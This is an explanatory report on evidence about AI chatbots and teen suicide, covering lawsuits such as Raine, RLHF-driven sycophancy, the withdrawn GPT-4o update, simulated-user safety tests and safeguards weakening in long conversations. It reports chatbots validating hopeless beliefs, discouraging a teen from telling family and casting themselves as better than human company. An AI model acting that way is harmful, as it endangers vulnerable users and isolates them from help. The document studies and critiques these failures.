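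This result is often cited as evidence of harm, but the researchers did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, and lonely people may talk for longer. The study also had no group without a chatbot. The participants' average age was 40, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, whereas the Raine complaint alleges nearly four hours.

Another month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), compared people who discussed emotional issues with an AI and people who discussed politics with one. The emotional group finished with slightly worse emotional health than the politics group, a difference of 0.06 of a standard deviation. But compared with people who had only a single session, the emotional group hadn't changed and the politics group had improved, so the emotional group seems more likely to have missed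 a benefit than to have been harmed.

There is more evidence of benefit, but it mostly concerns other products. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. Chatbots built to improve mental health or health habits reduced distress by 0.35 of a standard deviation compared with controls, a small-to-moderate effect. The reliable results came from programs that select prewritten replies. The result was inconclusive for generative chatbots, the kind that teenagers use.

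*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports preliminary benefits from a generative app, but the app was designed for wellbeing. Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one experiment in which they did about as well as a human stranger, and another in which daily texting with a randomly assigned peer worked better.

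Longer-term findings are less encouraging but harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 users answered the second survey, and a statistical correction can partly, but not fully, make up for losing 63% of the sample.

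*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This is about the most relevant result on whether mental health problems or AI dependence comes first, and it favours the companies. However, it is only one study, and its outcome was not suicide.

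*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,805 US adults, suggests how badly a simple comparison of suicide rates could mislead. After adjustment for other factors, people with suicidal ideation had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health support. About 18% of the sample had suicidal ideation, so roughly a third of heavy users would have it, compared with about a sixth of everyone else. If only people with suicidal ideation died by suicide, heavy users would do so at almost twice the rate of others even if chatbots had no effect. A researcher looking for r = 1.2 would have to distinguish it from this existing difference.

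Ueda and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could do harm without writing anything dangerous, by drawing people away from professional care. Of 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% said they had gone less often since they started using AI, though some may have done so because they felt better.

Users report both harmful and protective influence from chatbots. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Nationally, 13% would be about 2.7 million teenagers, more than the 2.4 million high-school students who seriously considered suicide in 2025. It's hard to believe both figures are right. Teenagers may have counted clumsy or fictional replies, and some give joke answers in surveys. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study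 in which 3% of adult students using a companion chatbot said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those students could be right, but they can't know what they would have done without it.

Clinical records depend less on the user's own theory of what caused the harm. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Six of these cases involved suicidality or self-harm. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively. These counts don't show how common either effect is, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots. The university also says that the study does not document a causal link.

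Collections of cases drawn from complaints or news stories are even weaker evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 reports from people who volunteered to describe harm, including four second-hand reports of suicide. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles whose evidence they could classify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots and only one on police or medical documents.

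The trials suggest that average effects on adults are small over a few weeks. They provide very little evidence about a suicidal 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot for hours every night, so we have to rely on case reports and suicide research that predates chatbots.

### Whether words alone can change the number of suicides

Research on contagion, the rise in suicides after media reports of suicide, makes it fairly clear that words can cause a death. In the BMJ in 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, a suicide researcher in Vienna, and his colleagues pooled 14 studies of coverage of a celebrity's suicide and reported that suicides rose by 13% in the following weeks. When the coverage named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%.

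Stories about suicide can also reduce the number of deaths. In 2010 Niederkrotenthaler's group compared Austrian newspaper reports with later suicide rates and found fewer suicides after stories about people who had thought of suicide and not acted on it. In 2017 the American rapper Logic released a song about a suicidal caller who gets help, with the national crisis line's number as its title. Over the 34 days when the song got the most attention, calls to the line rose by 6.9%, and the country had about 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%, though the uncertainty range is wide (36 to 453).

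Raising the subject of suicide does not seem to be dangerous in itself. In a 2005 trial with 2,342 New York high-school students, researchers found that asking about suicidal thoughts did not increase distress or suicidal ideation. The content of the answer matters more, so a chatbot could plausibly either help or harm.

The 13% figure can't be assumed to hold for chatbots. Readers of celebrity coverage may identify with a real person who died, while a chatbot conversation usually involves no such person. But a chatbot replies to a teenager's own situation, in private and for as long as the teenager likes, which a newspaper can't do.

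Suicide contagion from media is also easier to measure than harm from chatbots, because millions of people see the same story on a known date, but researchers can still disagree about it. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues found 29% more suicides than expected among Americans aged 10 to 17 in the month after Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a girl's suicide. Dan Romer reanalysed the data and found that the increase among boys was no greater than the increase in the month before the release. Researchers will have more room to disagree about chatbots, which spread over several years and wrote something different to every user.

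### The argument from earlier risk factors

The companies' best argument about contribution is that the teenager was already on course to die before using the chatbot, so the chatbot made no difference. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI's filing in the Raine case relies on Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts.

A history like Adam's raises the risk of suicide, and a jury that heard only about the chats would get a false picture. But "on course to die" is much too strong, because fewer than one in a thousand high-school students who seriously consider suicide in a year die by it. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from five decades and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance.

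A history of suicidal thoughts places a boy in a very large group at risk, but it does not explain why he died when nearly all the others lived. The families' claim that a chatbot caused the death has the same problem, because several hundred thousand teenagers in that group probably use a chatbot every day, and nearly all of them live too. Only the details of the individual case could distinguish between the two explanations, such as whether the teenager's plans changed after particular replies, or whether he had been about to tell someone.

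The families reply that safeguards such as crisis messages exist for vulnerable users, so a company can hardly excuse a safeguard's failure by showing that the user was vulnerable. According to OpenAI, Adam had also described his history to ChatGPT, so every risk factor the company cites from the chats is also a warning that its product received.

This is a strong reply about what the company owed him, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's replies contributed to his death. People often confuse the two questions in public argument. To prove that the replies contributed, the families need to show that a better response would probably have made a difference.

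Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None had used a crisis line, although the chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. This weakens both OpenAI's point that ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times and any claim that one more referral would have saved him. The families have a stronger argument when they allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out, because a parent who knows can give help that a referral doesn't provide.

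### Which studies would settle more

A study that followed teenagers and compared suicides among chatbot users and non-users would have to be enormous. Children's Safety Network's *Data Map Suicide Deaths* (2026) puts the suicide rate at ages 10 to 19 at 6.3 per 100,000 a year. If 12% of the group used chatbots and their suicide rate was 20% higher than that of non-users, researchers would need about 2,000 suicides to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to follow about 31 million teenagers for a year, or around three-quarters of all Americans of that age.

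Suicide attempts, as measured in surveys, are about a thousand times more common than suicide deaths, so the same calculation with attempts as the outcome gives roughly 30,000 students. A study of that size is expensive but feasible. It would still have to account for distressed teenagers seeking out chatbots, which a larger sample does not correct for.

One way around this is to compare the same person at different times. Zuromski and colleagues propose recruiting adolescents who have recently been suicidal, for example from a hospital ward, and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to, including chatbots. Participants could also share their chatbot transcripts. If suicidal thoughts regularly rose after certain kinds of reply, more than the teenager's mood earlier that day would predict, that would be much better evidence than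 anything available now.

Randomised trials would give even stronger evidence, but it would be unethical to assign a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that might encourage suicide. Trials with ordinary chatbots are possible for milder problems. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or no chatbot. Trials with young patients are difficult even when the chatbot is meant as treatment. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) is a termination report on a trial that recruited from psychiatric waiting lists in Japan.

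The companies could run the most useful trials themselves. When OpenAI or Character.AI introduces a safeguard, it could turn it on for a random half of eligible users a few weeks early, then compare how many in each half contacted a crisis line or told a parent. Both halves would end up with the safeguard, and nobody would get a worse product than they already had.

The most promising way to study deaths is probably to link records. Researchers would match chatbot accounts to death certificates and hospital records, then compare the conversations of users who died with those of similar users who were equally distressed at the start but survived. The CDC already runs an index that matches participants in health studies to death records. No university has access to enough people for such a study, but a company like OpenAI does, with hundreds of millions of users.

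Matching chatbot accounts to deaths would require a trusted third party and rules about who may read a dead teenager's messages. It would still miss some deaths, because many accounts lack a real name or a correct age.

Hospitals and state agencies have the health records and families have the phones, but only the chatbot companies have the conversations at scale. The companies also have figures on how many users click on a crisis link, which outside researchers can't get. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), but a company's own summary can't replace conversations linked to health records that others can analyse. The companies have little reason to volunteer their data while they are defending lawsuits, because plaintiffs would cite any finding that a chatbot raised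 the risk.

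## How training and product design turn a chatbot into an agreeable confidant

The replies quoted in the complaints are warm, mostly agree with the user, and often end with an invitation to keep talking. This style comes mostly from training, not from replies written by company staff, and several features of the product make it stronger.

### How ratings teach a model to agree

After a model has learned to continue text, companies commonly train it on people's preferences, in four steps:

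1. The model generates two or more replies to the same message.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The company trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score.
4. The company adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

Training can reward agreement even if nobody asks the raters to. Suppose a boy writes that his friends wouldn't miss him. One reply offers sympathy and treats this as true, and another gently questions it. If raters pick the first a little more often, the reward model gives replies of that kind a slightly higher score.

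A slight preference can grow a lot in step 4. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training. If all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies another, their result reduces to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

Here β is how hard the company trains for reward. In the usual reward model, the score difference between an agreeing reply and a correcting one is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With an illustrative β of 10, training would raise the share of replies in which the chatbot agrees from 30% to 76%. The outcome depends on the raters, because if they preferred the correcting reply 55% of the time, the same training would cut agreement from 30% to about 5%.

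Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On 30–40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than replies that corrected it, though corrections scored higher on most questions. A rater can look up the answers to these factual questions, but nobody can do that for a personal question such as whether a boy's friends would miss him.

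Human raters seem to favour agreement less than is usually claimed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In many of these cases the user was right, so agreeing was correct.

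The result from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own messages, is more worrying. The gap there was 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or relationships. These messages are probably the closest material in the three collections to a teenager confiding in a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own messages. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button also collects users' ratings of replies to their own messages.

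Companies also have another model rate replies using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria rewarded the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it.

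Language models have some tendency to agree with users even before they are trained on people's ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even the untuned models leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. When a user simply objected to an answer they had already given, the untuned models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave way more often. Giving way to objections is the more dangerous habit here, because a despairing teenager who is offered some hope will often object that the chatbot doesn't understand. The tests used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so it is a guess that the pattern carries over to teenagers' conversations with chatbots.

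### How agreeable recent models are

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The version that Science published in March 2026 reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

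The preprint also gives a 47% endorsement rate for statements about harmful actions, including self-harm, among replies that explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so about one reply in ten was an explicit endorsement.

People like being agreed with. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more balanced chatbot. Those with the sycophantic one rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to use it again, but they also came away more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. A company that selects for user satisfaction would therefore choose the chatbot that made people less willing to make amends.

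Training a chatbot to sound warmer can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 1,617 real conversations in which the chatbot's replies had been rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. On average, the warm models' factual error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models', and the gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better.

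The models trained to be warm still refused harmful requests as often as before, so a test that only measures whether a chatbot refuses to give dangerous instructions would miss their tendency to agree with false beliefs. The researchers used trivia and medical questions, but a sad person can also tell a chatbot a false belief such as "everyone would be better off without me."

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

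In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so agreeable that users noticed within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially thought that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

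Before OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, its automated tests looked fine. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because users liked the new version. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

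The Raine family's lawyers quote that admission as evidence about the chatbot Adam used, but he died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so he never used the version OpenAI was apologising for. The company went back to an earlier GPT-4o that it called more balanced, presumably much like the one Adam had used. The timing doesn't help OpenAI much, because if the complaint quotes his chats accurately, the earlier model was already agreeable enough to be dangerous.

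### What the product features add

Memory is the feature with the best evidence. The software saves facts about a user as text and adds them to the start of later conversations, so the model replies as if the user had just repeated them. This could help a despairing teenager because the model would still have what he said about an earlier suicide attempt. But the model could also treat the hopelessness he expressed last month as a permanent part of who he is.

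Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had written in May 2025 that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The study provides some evidence of a broad effect, although real memories are messier than these profiles.

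The law firm Edelson PC alleges that memory was on by default and that ChatGPT used it to store Adam's principles, beliefs and influences. The firm also alleges that ChatGPT ignored signs of danger that built up over the same months. If both allegations are true, ChatGPT used the details it had stored about Adam to sound close to him but not to protect him.

First-person expressions of empathy, such as "I understand" and "I'm here for you", can comfort someone, but they also suggest that a person is on the other end. According to the complaint, Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, and ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the side Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. That comparison puts his brother at a disadvantage, since he can know only what Adam tells him.

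Follow-up questions keep a conversation going. Counsellors ask them too, usually to find out how much danger someone is in and who could help. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT added offers to keep listening to replies that contained information about methods. Even a careful reply can encourage the user to keep talking. In October 2025 OpenAI published an example of a good reply to a user who preferred talking to AI over people. It tells the user that they deserve connection with others, then ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier.

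Crisis lines also answer all night, so constant availability is not a fault in itself. But a chatbot will keep replying to hundreds of messages a day unless the company builds in a limit, while a friend would become exhausted or frightened and would probably tell someone. OpenAI says it has added gentle reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

Companion chatbots also play a fictional character, which the operator or another user describes in writing. Staying in character can make it harder for the chatbot to help, because giving a helpline number would mean stepping out of the story. This may have happened in Sewell Setzer's last exchange.

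The Raine complaint alleges that by March 2025 Adam was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, with sessions often running past 2 a.m., and that 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. According to the complaint, the conversations later exceeded 650 messages a day, including ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that only 0.15% of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It gives the same estimate for users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, though the two groups only partly overlap. OpenAI's signs of attachment include neglecting real relationships, obligations or one's own wellbeing for the chatbot. A lonely teenager who never mentions such things would be easy to miss, so the true share could be quite a bit higher.

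### Testing chatbots on simulated users in crisis

The most direct comparison of products is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers wrote profiles of six people, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy, each in two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. Between May and July 2026, a language model played these people in 20-turn conversations with the public versions of six products. The researchers tested Character.AI with three characters, one bullying, one friendly and one a therapist. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 960 conversations.

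Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as confirming hopeless beliefs, playing down the danger or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. It could flag one reply for several of these behaviours.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Average flags per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
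| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4 or 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, did about as badly as the companion apps. Even the two safest products had at least one flag in nearly half of their conversations. When the two teenage profiles were at the stage of suicidal thoughts, the companion apps averaged 10.6 flags, more than twice as many as the general-purpose chatbots. Character.AI bans open-ended chat for under-18s, so its results matter mainly for teenagers its age checks miss.

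The persona changed the kind of harm more than the amount. When the simulated user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the bully persona shamed them between four and five times per conversation, while the best friend persona almost never did. When the user had a plan, the best friend received the most flags of any product, about 21 per conversation, many for agreeing with hopeless beliefs or making death sound peaceful.

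The flag most relevant to dependence is for presenting the chatbot as better than human company or as a replacement for it. At the stage of suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5 averaged 2.5 of these flags per conversation, and they made up most of its total. Character.AI averaged about the same, Replika 1.3 and Grok 4. Yet the general-purpose chatbots also encouraged contact with other people about five times as often as the companion apps did. A chatbot can do both in one conversation, as allegedly happened in Adam Raine's.

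Liao and colleagues also write that warmth can deepen dependence, commenting on one conversation in which Grok accepted an elderly widow's wish to die as honest, declined to suggest a doctor and offered to be there at any hour. They did not measure dependence, and could not have, because a language model played the widow for 20 turns. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) is better evidence because it followed real people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot, and its main result is the one in the title.

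The exact rates may be unreliable. The simulated users spoke in a Singaporean style that may suit some models better than others. The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, which could have raised GPT-5.5's score. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, which is not the same as checking the labels GPT-5.4 gave to thousands of replies. Still, these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as that between 10% and 90%.

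### Whether companies put engagement before safety

The Raines' lawyers claim that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent and keep them talking. They point to the features described above and to replies that prolonged conversations about suicide. They also cite a rule change in May 2024. OpenAI had previously told ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, but now told it to give users a space to feel heard. They add that OpenAI brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day and, according to press reports, squeezed months of safety testing into a week.

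The features and replies show that ChatGPT kept people talking, but they are weak evidence of intent, because a company that just wanted a helpful assistant might also build in memory and follow-up questions. The rushed launch shows only that the company hurried. In the complaint's section on engagement, the lawyers quote no internal document that sets a target for time spent or treats dependence as a goal. Such a document may exist and could emerge during the lawsuit.

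OpenAI says ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space" and guide people towards friends, family or professionals. It says its reward signals cover correctness and safety as well as whether users like a reply. It also withdrew a version that users in its A/B test had liked, which a company interested only in engagement would have been slow to do. In October 2025 it reported that an update had cut poor replies about emotional reliance by about 80%, by its own definitions and measurements. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models only then, 17 months after GPT-4o's launch.

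OpenAI's explanation of the April update may be the best evidence for the plaintiffs. Experts had doubts about the update, but users rated it well, and the company went with the ratings. If a company keeps whichever version people like best, and people like agreement, its product will become more sycophantic even if nobody wanted users to become dependent.

OpenAI's financial incentive to encourage heavy use is less clear-cut than the complaint suggests. Adam paid a flat fee for ChatGPT Plus, so his 650 messages a day probably made him expensive to serve. But investors value a large and loyal user base, and the lawyers note that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Companion apps have a stronger incentive because they sell relationships.

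Users' preferences add to the pressure to make chatbots agreeable. In the 2026 experiments on sycophancy and close relationships, most participants given a choice of chatbots picked the sycophantic one because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy in which about 10% expressed positive feelings and about 9% serious concern. Some defenders compared the sycophancy to validation, a technique therapists use.

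They have a point, because a flat refusal, the alternative in the complaint, is also dangerous. It may leave a boy alone at 2 a.m., having told nobody else, with the impression that he can't talk about the subject. Mental health first aid, a widely taught course for non-professionals, teaches helpers to listen without judging, assess the danger and encourage the person to get help.

A therapist who validates a patient accepts that the pain is real without agreeing that death is the answer. The evaluation by Liao and colleagues makes the same distinction, and its results suggest that a chatbot can do this too. In conversations at the stage of suicidal thoughts, the general-purpose chatbots showed about 11 instances of nonjudgmental listening per conversation, compared with 7 for the companion apps. They also referred the user to crisis help in 83% of those conversations, compared with 5% for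 the companion apps. When the simulated 13-year-old said that everyone would be better off without her, both Claude and GPT-5.5 replied kindly and immediately asked whether she was thinking of hurting herself.

Companies can make a chatbot that is both warm and willing to disagree, although Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that training for warmth alone will make disagreement rarer. It is plausible that warmth keeps a suicidal person open to help, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether people in distress are more likely to call a helpline or tell a parent after a warm reply than after a cooler one.

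## How safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on

A chatbot can respond well when a teenager first mentions suicide and badly a few hundred messages later. OpenAI admitted this in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a blog post it published on the day the Raines sued. It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chat in which ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

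### Why length matters

Salmani and Lewis (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that companies usually train models for safety on single harmful requests and give feedback on one reply at a time. A model trained this way may reply carefully to "I want to die" as an opening message, but its training may have included very few examples of the same words after two hours of talk about school, music and a breakup.

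The model also continues whatever text is already there, including its own earlier replies. If a chatbot has agreed forty times that a boy's family doesn't understand him, it will most likely agree again. Answering one borderline question makes it more likely to answer another, because the text now looks like a conversation in which such questions get answered. As the conversation grows, the system prompt, which may contain the operator's safety instructions, becomes a tiny share of the text. Models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in very long conversations the software may drop the oldest messages, possibly including the one in which the boy said he was suicidal.

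People may also reveal distress a little at a time. A girl might write on Monday that she is tired of everything, mention on Wednesday that she has given away her guitar, and ask on Friday how long a dog takes to settle with a new owner. The question about the dog looks harmless unless the chatbot connects it with the other two messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also describes requests that look ordinary until someone reads them alongside earlier signs of distress.

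Long conversations would produce more failures even if safeguards never weakened, because they contain more replies. If each reply independently had a 3% chance of being unsafe, about 26% of ten-reply conversations would include at least one unsafe reply. A test has to compare early replies with late ones to show that safeguards weaken.

Salmani and Lewis compared three openly available models' first replies with their later ones as a simulated user kept pressing for the same harmful answer. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. That share fell to 38–61% after 11 further messages and 15–44% after 101, counting messages from both the user and the model. The two prompts concerned medical advice and weapons, not suicide.

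Other experiments suggest that how much safeguards weaken depends a lot on the model. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers ran 15 models through the same scripted 30-day conversation with a simulated user and found four patterns in how the models came to recognise a mental health problem.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports scores for how well models detected a crisis in ten-turn conversations. When the simulated user was a lonely retiree becoming dependent on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score fell from 10.0 to 4.0 by the eighth turn, while GPT-5-mini held at 9.87. The initial 10.0 is weak evidence of skill because there was no crisis to detect yet. In a conversation about suicidal ideation, GPT-4o started behind GPT-5-mini and caught up only around the ninth or tenth turn, after the user had made the crisis completely explicit. GPT-4o may have been slow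 to pick up hints in both conversations. If so, its score would start low when the hints come early and drop when they come late, which can look like a weakening safeguard.

### What single-turn tests miss

In the Raine complaint, lawyers at Edelson PC say that GPT-4o scored 100% on OpenAI's single-turn test for self-harm instructions, which scores one reply to one message, but 73.5% on a multi-turn test, which scores replies through a whole conversation. They attribute both figures to the system card for GPT-5, the document on safety testing that OpenAI published with that model in August 2025. They argue that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o safe based almost entirely on isolated prompts.

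The 26.5-point difference is probably not all due to length. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says it introduced a harder set of test conversations, based on challenging examples from real use, because models were scoring close to the maximum on its older tests. The 73.5% probably comes from this harder set, in which case GPT-4o was tested on conversations that were more difficult as well as longer.

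Multi-turn tests can also be easy for models to pass. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports how GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did on several published tests. On a multi-turn test about self-harm and suicide, all three gave safe replies nearly every time. They did worse on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's single prompts about the same subjects, where a judging model rated between 12% and 44% of their replies harmful. The choice of questions seems to matter at least as much as the number of turns.

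The contrast in the complaint still supports the narrower claim that GPT-4o's perfect score on single messages was weak evidence of how it would reply in difficult conversations.

The lawyers themselves call the long-conversation explanation a distraction. They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, and that the real fault was OpenAI's decision to drop its rule that ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. This is slightly at odds with their other argument, that OpenAI hid the weakening of its safeguards, though both could be true. Better training on long conversations would do little to prevent harm if the first reply is already wrong.

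### OpenAI's later scores

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 had behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult self-harm and suicide conversations, up from 77% for the August version. It also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations that it had selected as likely to go wrong.

OpenAI deliberately picked hard cases and warns that the error rates are not representative of ordinary use, so the 9% failure rate in the first test is not an estimate of how often real conversations about suicide go wrong. The higher score on long conversations comes from a different test set, so it doesn't show that long conversations are safer than short ones.

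A bigger problem is that OpenAI decided what counted as a good reply and used automated scoring. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so even experts don't share one standard. They also found 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. The long-conversation test seems to have covered requests for self-harm instructions, so a chatbot could refuse all of these and still agree with a teenager who says nobody would miss her.

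OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses a looser measure, based on whether a reply avoids content that the company's policy forbids. On hard cases about self-harm instructions, the score rose from 80.5% in August to 89.0% in October, so about one in nine still produced a forbidden reply. On cases about the intent to self-harm, it rose from 87.4% to 93.3%.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported that new training and policies had improved safe responses in long self-harm and suicide conversations by 50%, but it didn't give the earlier rate. If this means the share of safe responses grew by half, it was at most 67% before, since it can't exceed 100%. That is well below the "over 95%" reported in October. The newer test was presumably harder or measured something different, such as whether ChatGPT noticed a danger that emerged gradually.

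The same update addressed risk that builds up across separate chats. When a conversation contains signs of serious danger, a model now writes short notes, which OpenAI calls safety summaries. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. They might have helped it respond to the warning signs it allegedly ignored in Adam Raine's case. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes. On GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in self-harm and suicide cases that spanned several conversations, but OpenAI again gave no baseline.

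Since GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI has used extended conversations with simulated users to test how its models respond to self-harm. This is closer to what outside researchers do, although OpenAI still writes the test and reports the result.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most informative outside test of chatbot safety for teenagers. Researchers from the AI-testing company Vals AI and Stanford University worked with 12 American clinicians who had treated adolescents. The clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, each with an opening message, facts the teenager might reveal later, and a description of what a safe reply should include.

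The researchers wanted to know how a chatbot's replies change when the same teenager behaves differently, so they made the conversations branch:

1. A language model plays the teenager and talks to the chatbot, following the scenario but adapting its messages to the replies.
2. The conversation reaches a point where the chatbot asks about something the teenager hasn't shared, suggests outside help, or refuses a request.
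3. The software copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different response from the teenager. If the chatbot suggested telling a parent, for example, the teenager agrees in one copy and declines in the other.
4. Another model scores each finished conversation.

Everything before the split is identical, so a consistent difference afterwards must come from how the teenager responded. Branching turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions. The researchers tested these on 18 chatbots, with and without an added system prompt, producing 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges each.

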